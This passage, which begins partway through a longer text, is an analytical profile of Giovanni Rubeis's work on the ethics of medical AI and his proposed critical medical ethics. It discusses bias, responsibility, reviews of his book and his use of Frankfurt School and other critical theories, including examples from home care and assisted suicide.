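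Evidence on trust gives his preference some support. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship*, a review of studies, found that when satisfaction fell, people were mainly dissatisfied with the AI-supported process rather than the physician. This happened more often in scenarios that were simulated or gave AI a prominent role. In one of the studies, most of the 105 physicians expected AI to have no effect on the relationship as long as humans kept oversight, although physicians' expectations are weak evidence of how patients will feel.

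### The seven lessons

Rubeis ends the book with seven lessons for the present instead of a conventional conclusion. In the abstract of *Instead of a Conclusion* (2024), he calls them a compass for dealing with the effects of AI on practices, relationships and environments. According to Ma, their main themes are transparency, accountability and attention to the social determinants of health. Ma thinks Rubeis chose the word "lessons" because it suggests reflection and adaptability rather than rigid rules.

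Rubeis told the AITEC Podcast that one of his most important messages was that people can still shape medical AI, but not for long. He wants medical experts and patient groups to work with developers now, and guessed that they had three to five years before everyone would have to live with "whatever is out there". This fits an article he published in 2024, which Karl Landsteiner University's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin* (2024) summarises as saying that nobody can predict whether AI will make medicine better or worse, but people can steer its development.

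He gave no calculation for the three to five years, and said he was no great fan of predictions. Hospitals can still replace software and parliaments can still change laws after that, but it will probably be harder because staff will have built their routines around the existing systems.

### His views in July 2026

When the University of Graz interviewed him in July 2026, Rubeis said that AI could be both beneficial and dangerous for medicine, depending on who designs it, how and for what purpose.

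He said that diverse training data and technical checks can reduce bias but not eliminate it. He had set a much stricter standard in the podcast, saying that medical AI must work for everyone or medicine cannot use it. He was rejecting an excuse he sometimes hears in Austria, that bias is a minor problem there because the country has few Black residents. Taken literally, the two statements together would rule out all medical AI. The same standard would also rule out many drugs, since he points out that clinical trials underrepresent women, ethnic minorities and people over 60. A more workable test would be whether the people an AI system serves worst are better off with it than with the care they get now.

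He was fairly positive about chatbots as a first point of contact because they have unlimited time and always stay friendly, which doctors and psychologists cannot manage to the same extent. But he said that AI cannot fulfil the promise of an empathetic relationship. Igoumenidis and Velonaki mention researchers who expect chatbots to surpass humans in empathetic communication. Both views could be right, because a chatbot may use kinder words than a tired doctor without taking on a doctor's obligations. Rubeis says, for example, that professionals must make sure each patient understands what a treatment means, its risks and the alternatives.

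His main social worry was that cost-cutting might mean people who can afford it see a human while AI treats everyone else, and that the system might tolerate misdiagnoses because it still saved money. In the podcast he had feared almost the reverse, an "elite technology for an elite group" that works best for people who are well represented in the data. The two fears are compatible, since a cheap chatbot and an elaborate digital twin are different products. However, even a cheap chatbot may be an improvement for people who currently see no doctor.

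The size of the savings is also uncertain. Igoumenidis and Velonaki cite reviews which found that estimates of savings are often too high once the costs of infrastructure, integration and maintenance are included. Rubeis argues that considering ethics from the start costs more at first but saves on compensation later. That saving depends on injured patients receiving compensation, but he has just described a system that might not be held accountable for its mistakes.

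### Causality and responsibility

In the Karl Landsteiner University portrait from about 2023, Rubeis said that AI could never replace a human because it identifies correlations in vast amounts of data but lacks "the human ability to determine causality".

This warning is sound for programs that only learn to predict outcomes from records. For example, a hospital might send pneumonia patients who also have asthma straight to intensive care, so that fewer of them die. A program that learned from the hospital's records might treat asthma as a sign of low risk. Its predictions would be accurate until doctors relied on them to send asthma patients home.

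The claim is out of date as a statement about AI in general. Language models learn from textbooks, trial reports and other texts in which people have explained what causes what. By 2026 they can take a case history, suggest competing causes for a symptom, propose a test to tell them apart and use the result to revise the diagnosis. Doctors also get most of their causal knowledge from other people's research, though one may doubt that the models understand it as humans do. The recent warnings concern different weaknesses. Igoumenidis and Velonaki still consider it far-fetched that AI could entirely replace physicians, mainly because of the therapeutic relationship and the range of work in medical practice. The Harvard researchers worry about changes of clinical setting. Their concern supports Rubeis's point that AI can lack context, which is a separate question from whether it can reason about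 causes.

Two of his own examples also count against the claim. He praised digital twins for predicting how a drug would affect a patient, but that is a causal prediction, and a twin that captured only correlations could not make it reliably. He also recalled that researchers in the United States long looked for genetic reasons why people of colour have more cardiovascular disease, before they found the explanation in social circumstances such as poor housing and low income. Human researchers made that mistake and corrected it with better questions and data, which AI systems can also use.

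In the Graz interview, he based his case for human responsibility on the fact that an AI system's performance depends heavily on human choices. This would remain true of a system that reasoned better than any doctor, so his case does not need the claim about causality. A program cannot make amends, whereas a manufacturer can withdraw a faulty product and a hospital can pay damages.

Rubeis acknowledged in the podcast that nobody has settled which humans should answer for a mistake. The American College of Physicians emphasises the doctor's part. In its position paper, it asks physicians to ground their use of AI in professional responsibility and the relationship with the patient, according to ICT&Health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* (2026). A doctor can fairly answer for ignoring a warning, but hardly for an error in training data that only the developer has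 seen. Full liability could also give doctors a strong incentive to stop thinking independently, because when a program is usually right, wrongly overruling it is harder to defend than wrongly following it.

### Reviews of the book

Ma, a student at Stanford University, gave the book an almost entirely positive review in April 2025. Ma admired how Rubeis connects technical and philosophical ideas with clinical practice, and saw his critique of technical solutionism as a central contribution. Ma also welcomed his support for narrative medicine, which gives weight to patients' own stories.

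Ephraim, who teaches at Prince Sultan University in Saudi Arabia, praised the book's structure and its background chapters but was more critical. In the chapter on environments, Rubeis describes "learning healthcare systems", which continually use their data to improve care and need staff with new skills. Ephraim objects that Rubeis ignores the economic and psychosocial difficulties of adopting them in countries whose health services lack money, staff and equipment. This is the most serious criticism in either review. It also applies to the fear of two-tier care, which makes sense only where there are enough doctors for an upper tier.

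Ephraim would also like a future edition to cover the economics of medical AI, including which companies dominate the market and who cannot afford their products. Rubeis had written about companies that profit from health data in "Liquid Health", which he cites in the closing chapter, but that is a different subject from market power and prices. Ephraim also asks for a glossary, a discussion of social media, and tests of ideas such as the "smart city".

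The reviewers disagree about how accessible the book is. Ma recommends it to a broad audience, while Ephraim warns that readers without some background in AI and healthcare may find it difficult. A third reviewer, Muhammed Parviz, praises its philosophical depth and mentions "some underexplored areas".

### The German edition

Springer published the German edition, *Ethik der KI in der Medizin*, in 2026. An AI system translated it from the English under Rubeis's supervision. He told the University of Graz that the quality fluctuated wildly, with excellent passages followed two sentences later by glaring errors. Some errors were technical terms, such as "informed consent", that the system translated although he wanted to keep them in English. He noticed the errors because he knew what the English text meant, an advantage few patients have when a chatbot explains their diagnosis. He checked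 and revised the entire German text, but was still glad that the publisher had risked the experiment.

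## The case for a critical medical ethics

Much of Rubeis's criticism of digital medicine is about power: who collects the data, who is missing from them, and who decides what software a ward will use. In *Grundzüge einer kritischen Medizinethik* (2024), "Foundations of critical medical ethics", he argues that his whole discipline lacks the concepts to analyse such questions. His remedy is a critical medical ethics, which would take those concepts from critical social theories. The argument has four premises:

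1. Social power shapes what clinicians and patients can do.
2. A medical ethics that concentrates on doctor and patient misses this.
3. Empirical research supplies findings, but not the concepts needed to interpret them.
4. Critical theories supply such concepts.

He concludes that medical ethics should adopt them.

### Power, doctors and patients

To support his claim about power, Rubeis cites the unequal access to care that the Covid-19 pandemic exposed and the financial pressure that influences medical decisions. He also cites the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion throughout the United States. This may be the clearest example, because in a state that bans abortion, a doctor and patient can agree on an abortion and still be unable to proceed.

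He then argues that ethicists who care only about a good relationship between doctor and patient undermine their own efforts, because they ignore what makes such a relationship possible. He says, for instance, that medical ethics does not discuss violence against doctors at all, but he cites no survey of the literature to support this sweeping claim. In a sequel written in English, *Critical bioethics* (2026), he acknowledges "countless articles" on the social determinants of health. There he makes the narrower and more convincing complaint that ethicists treat racism, gender inequality and colonialism as separate topics and have no common method for studying the power behind them.

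Many ethicists have tried to get closer to real life by borrowing methods from the social sciences, such as interviews and observation. Rubeis welcomes this "empirical turn", which began in the late 1990s, but thinks it is not enough. He cites Kant's claim that intuitions without concepts are blind. Suppose an interview study finds that most patients on a ward sign whatever the doctor suggests. An ethicist without a concept of power could report this as trust and never think to ask whether the patients felt able to refuse.

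Rubeis accepts that the social sciences already have such concepts. He argues that medical ethicists adopted the methods of the social sciences but not their theories.

### Principlism and the objection from justice

One of his targets is principlism, the approach to medical ethics that weighs respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set it out in a book first published in 1979 and kept developing it through the 2019 edition, according to DRZE's *Prinzipien der Bioethik*. Gantner (2025) notes in *Medium sein* that the principles are so well established that ethicists call them the "Georgetown mantra".

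Rubeis objects that such principles are presented as universal but leave out the circumstances in which people live. A principlist can answer that justice is one of the four principles. His best reply would be that power affects all of them. An ethicist who considers inequality only under "justice" may still discuss autonomy as if everyone had the same chance to exercise it.

This shows a weakness in how people use principlism, but hardly a flaw in the theory. Beauchamp and Childress themselves point out that doctors who disagree with a patient's values sometimes express this by questioning the patient's capacity to decide. Their approach allows ethicists to notice power, but Rubeis wants a method that makes them look for it every time.

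### Epistemic injustice

Rubeis also says that medical ethics increasingly faces epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as knowers. The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term, but *The relationship between capacity and credibility* points out that Black feminist, critical race and decolonial scholars had long studied such wrongs.

Fricker distinguished two forms of epistemic injustice. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to believe someone less than they deserve, as when a doctor dismisses a woman's account of her pain as too emotional. Hermeneutical injustice is a gap in a society's shared concepts. *Multi-professional healthcare teams, medical dominance, and institutional epistemic injustice* explains that such gaps affect people who have little part in fields like science, law and journalism, and make it hard for them to understand their own experience or explain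 it to others.

Rubeis uses the idea more broadly. According to Karl Landsteiner University, he is interested in groups that Big Data and AI underrepresent. A patient whose group is missing from a data set may suffer even if every doctor believes her and she has the words to describe her experience, so this wrong does not fit neatly into either of Fricker's forms.

The evidence for epistemic injustice in healthcare is also disputed. Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, object that the field lacks empirical evidence and relies on individual cases. They also consider the relationship between doctor and patient inherently asymmetrical. *A reply to “Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare”* accepts that the roles differ but denies that this makes patients passive. When doctors understand a condition poorly, patient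 communities sometimes start the research themselves.

The dispute matters for Rubeis because a difference in power or knowledge is not always unjust. Patients benefit, for example, when their surgeon knows more than they do. In the 2026 article he defines structural inequalities as "unjustified" differences in access, power and resources. Judging a difference unjustified requires a standard of justice, which his concepts do not provide. He mentions the philosopher Norman Daniels, who treats fair access to health as a matter of equal opportunity, and a theory of that kind could provide the standard.

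### What he takes from the Frankfurt School

The Frankfurt School was a group of philosophers and social scientists, among them Max Horkheimer, Theodor W. Adorno and Herbert Marcuse, who worked at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt from the early 1930s. They combined Marxist ideas with psychoanalysis and other sources, and called their approach Critical Theory. They held that people create social conditions, and that a scholar who merely records these conditions helps to keep them in place. Rubeis takes three concepts from the Frankfurt School.

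**Dialectic** is the contradiction between the ideal a concept expresses and what happens in practice. A hospital may promise self-determination and then treat a signature as proof that the patient has it. Rubeis would ask what the patient needs in order to decide for herself. If those conditions are missing, he says, people should create them, for example by removing structural discrimination, rather than weaken the concept to fit the practice.

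**Totality** means that nobody can understand individuals apart from the society they live in. People therefore differ in their capacity for self-determination, which depends on things like income, education and social status.

**Instrumental reason** looks for the most efficient means to an end without asking whether the end is reasonable. Rubeis sees it in medicine when saving money becomes an end in itself, and when researchers reduce people to packets of data. His example is assistive technology for older people, which supporters recommend as an answer to the shortage of carers. He thinks this hides other options, such as better pay and training, and that one could analyse the shortage itself as implicit age discrimination. Better pay may still not attract enough carers in an ageing society, so the technology could be part of the answer.

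An old objection to the concept of dialectic is that statements about how things are cannot prove how they ought to be. The philosopher Daniel Callahan raised a similar problem for empirical ethics in 1999. Rubeis can answer that he takes the norm from the concept and uses social facts only to show how far practice falls short of it. This answer works as long as everyone accepts the ideal, but it doesn't settle how much self-determination is enough or what to do when self-determination conflicts with another value, such as safety.

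Another difficulty is that the Frankfurt School was suspicious of moral philosophy. Adorno doubted that anyone could live rightly in a wrong society, a view that gives little guidance to a nurse who has to make an immediate decision. Rubeis mentions this tension in 2024 but sets it aside. In 2026 he says it does not matter for his purpose, because he wants to improve bioethics and needs only some of the school's concepts. This selective borrowing is reasonable, but it means he cannot rely on the authority of Critical Theory as a whole and has to show that the concepts are useful in medical cases.

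### Feminist, postcolonial, queer and technology studies

Later scholars applied the same interest in power to particular areas, and Rubeis draws on several of them.

Feminist theorists criticise medicine for treating the male body as the norm. They have also developed the concept of relational autonomy, the idea that people can decide for themselves because of their relationships with others.

Postcolonial scholars examine how discrimination affects medicine across generations and ask whether the worldwide dominance of Western medical ethics is a form of intellectual imperialism. Critical race theorists object when researchers use white people as the benchmark or attribute the effects of discrimination to biology.

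Queer and gender theorists question medical norms about sex and identity. Rubeis mentions the treatment of intersex children, so-called conversion therapies and the stigma attached to AIDS.

He takes the idea that data are a social product from science and technology studies, which examine how society and technology shape each other. He bases his criticism of digital positivism on this idea. He also adopts the term "ontic occlusion" for cases where a data model leaves people out and nobody addresses their needs.

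Rubeis aims to make medicine fairer for everyone. He thinks critical theories such as queer theory should always inform medical ethics, not only when a patient is queer, because ethicists can use them to test whether supposedly universal principles really are universal. A hospital form that recognises only spouses and children as close contacts, for example, fails some queer patients, but also a widower whose closest companion is a friend.

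### Example: a patient's choice after a broken hip

Rubeis uses self-determination as his test case throughout the article but does not follow a single patient. Suppose a 79-year-old retired cleaner, who came to Austria as a migrant worker, has broken her hip. The hospital offers her a place in a nursing home or a monitoring system in her own flat. A doctor explains both options clearly, and the woman understands them. Nobody pressures her, and she chooses the monitoring system and signs. Someone applying the standard analysis of informed consent would check whether she was informed, had capacity and was free from coercion, and would find nothing wrong.

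| Perspective | What it could reveal about her decision |
|---|---|
| Dialectic | She really wanted a daily visit from a carer, but the hospital takes her signature as proof of self-determination. |
| Totality | A patient with a larger pension could have paid for a carer privately. |
| Instrumental reason | The health service favours monitoring because it costs less, and nobody has asked what would give her a good life at home. |
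| Feminist theory | The plan works only if her daughter answers every alarm, unpaid. |
| Postcolonial and critical race theory | After decades of dismissive treatment, she no longer asks doctors for anything they have not offered. |
| Queer and gender theory | The form has no space for the friend she lives with. |
| Science and technology studies | The developers tested the software on other groups, so it may misread the way she walks. |

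A thoughtful doctor could find out some of this by asking. Doctors also have to mention reasonable alternatives when they seek consent, but they can't offer a carer when there is none. Rubeis says in the 2026 article that a fair procedure is therefore not enough, and that ethicists must also ask whether the available options allow an autonomous decision.

Rubeis sums up his position as daring "more theory", and he expects the objection that this makes ethics less useful at the bedside. He replies that his approach starts from clinical practice and examines the conditions under which people act, so it does not impose abstract principles. He also rejects the assumption that bioethics is only about clinical decisions.

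His reply shows that the theory is relevant, but the doctor in the example must still discharge her patient this week and cannot raise the patient's pension. The analysis would be more useful to the people who plan home care or decide what the hospital buys. Neither article works through a real case from the first analysis to a recommendation.

### Assisted suicide as a test of the approach

Gerber's *Critical Medical Ethics as an Approach to the Debate About Assisted Suicide* (2025) appears to be the only published response that discusses the programme in detail. Gerber, who works on the history of medicine in Dresden, supports the approach but calls it "rather preliminary".

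In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that people have a right to a self-determined death, whether or not they are ill or suffering. Parliament has not yet passed a law to regulate access. Supporters of relying on autonomy alone say it protects people from others' judgements about whether their lives are worth living. Gerber argues that these judgements can return when a professional assesses whether someone can decide freely. In Spain, for example, a father went to court to stop the euthanasia of his paraplegic adult daughter after an expert board approved it. His lawyers argued that a personality disorder affected her judgement.

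Gerber then compares the ideal of autonomy with practice. According to the first German studies, assisted suicide usually costs several thousand euros, and the same person often assesses the patient's free will and assists with the suicide. People who want to die speak less of autonomy than of fears such as losing control or becoming a burden. Gerber connects these fears with an overburdened and commercialised care system.

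This analysis could easily lead to paternalism, because if society shapes every wish, a doctor might dismiss any wish as not really the patient's own. Gerber rejects that step. She wants society to change the conditions that make people want to die, but she wants others to respect their requests in the meantime, even requests that seem irrational.

Gerber's article is the best evidence so far that the approach can add something to a real debate. It also shows how much the approach depends on empirical research, since much of the argument relies on studies of costs and motives. But she criticises the lack of safeguards without calling for stricter rules, which leaves lawmakers with little guidance.

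### How new is it?

The author's note at Akademibokhandeln calls Rubeis the founder of critical medical ethics. He is more modest in the 2024 article, where he writes that its aim is not new, calls it a first step and admits that he discusses the theories only briefly.

Other scholars had used similar names. The sociologist Adam Hedgecoe wrote about "critical bioethics" in 2004, and Vilhjálmur Árnason published "Toward critical bioethics" in 2015. In 2026, Rubeis sorted such earlier work by what its authors meant by "critical". Some authors test whether arguments are clear and sound. Others question the discipline's habits, such as its emphasis on autonomy. A third group uses social science, either to improve bioethics or to criticise it as an institution. Rubeis wants to keep elements of each and add a focus on power.

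Feminist and postcolonial bioethicists had that focus before him, as he acknowledges. He adds an attempt to build a general method for medical ethics on the concepts of the Frankfurt School. Gerber also knew of no systematic use of Critical Theory in international medical ethics. But this attempt had forerunners, such as the physician Alexander Mitscherlich, who was close to the school and analysed Nazi medical crimes in their social context instead of blaming only individuals. Rubeis can fairly claim to have founded a programme with this name and method, but the idea of a critical ethics of medicine is older.

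The 2026 article presents the programme as "a new paradigm" and gives it a more political purpose. Rubeis writes of "techno-feudalism", an alliance between large technology companies and the far right that gives great power to a few. One of his examples is that the US National Institutes of Health is not allowed to use words such as "diversity" in official documents. He argues that ethicists who stay impassive affirm this situation. Readers can find his concepts useful without accepting this diagnosis, since the patient with the broken hip would face the same choice under a moderate government. He ends by saying that the real work, analysing particular issues, is still to come.

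In his slides on nursing, Rubeis (2025) placed *Ethics of Medical AI* within critical medical ethics. According to the University of Graz, his unit there has based its research on this approach since 2026 and treats power asymmetries as an essential factor in health and illness, access to care and the exercise of autonomy.
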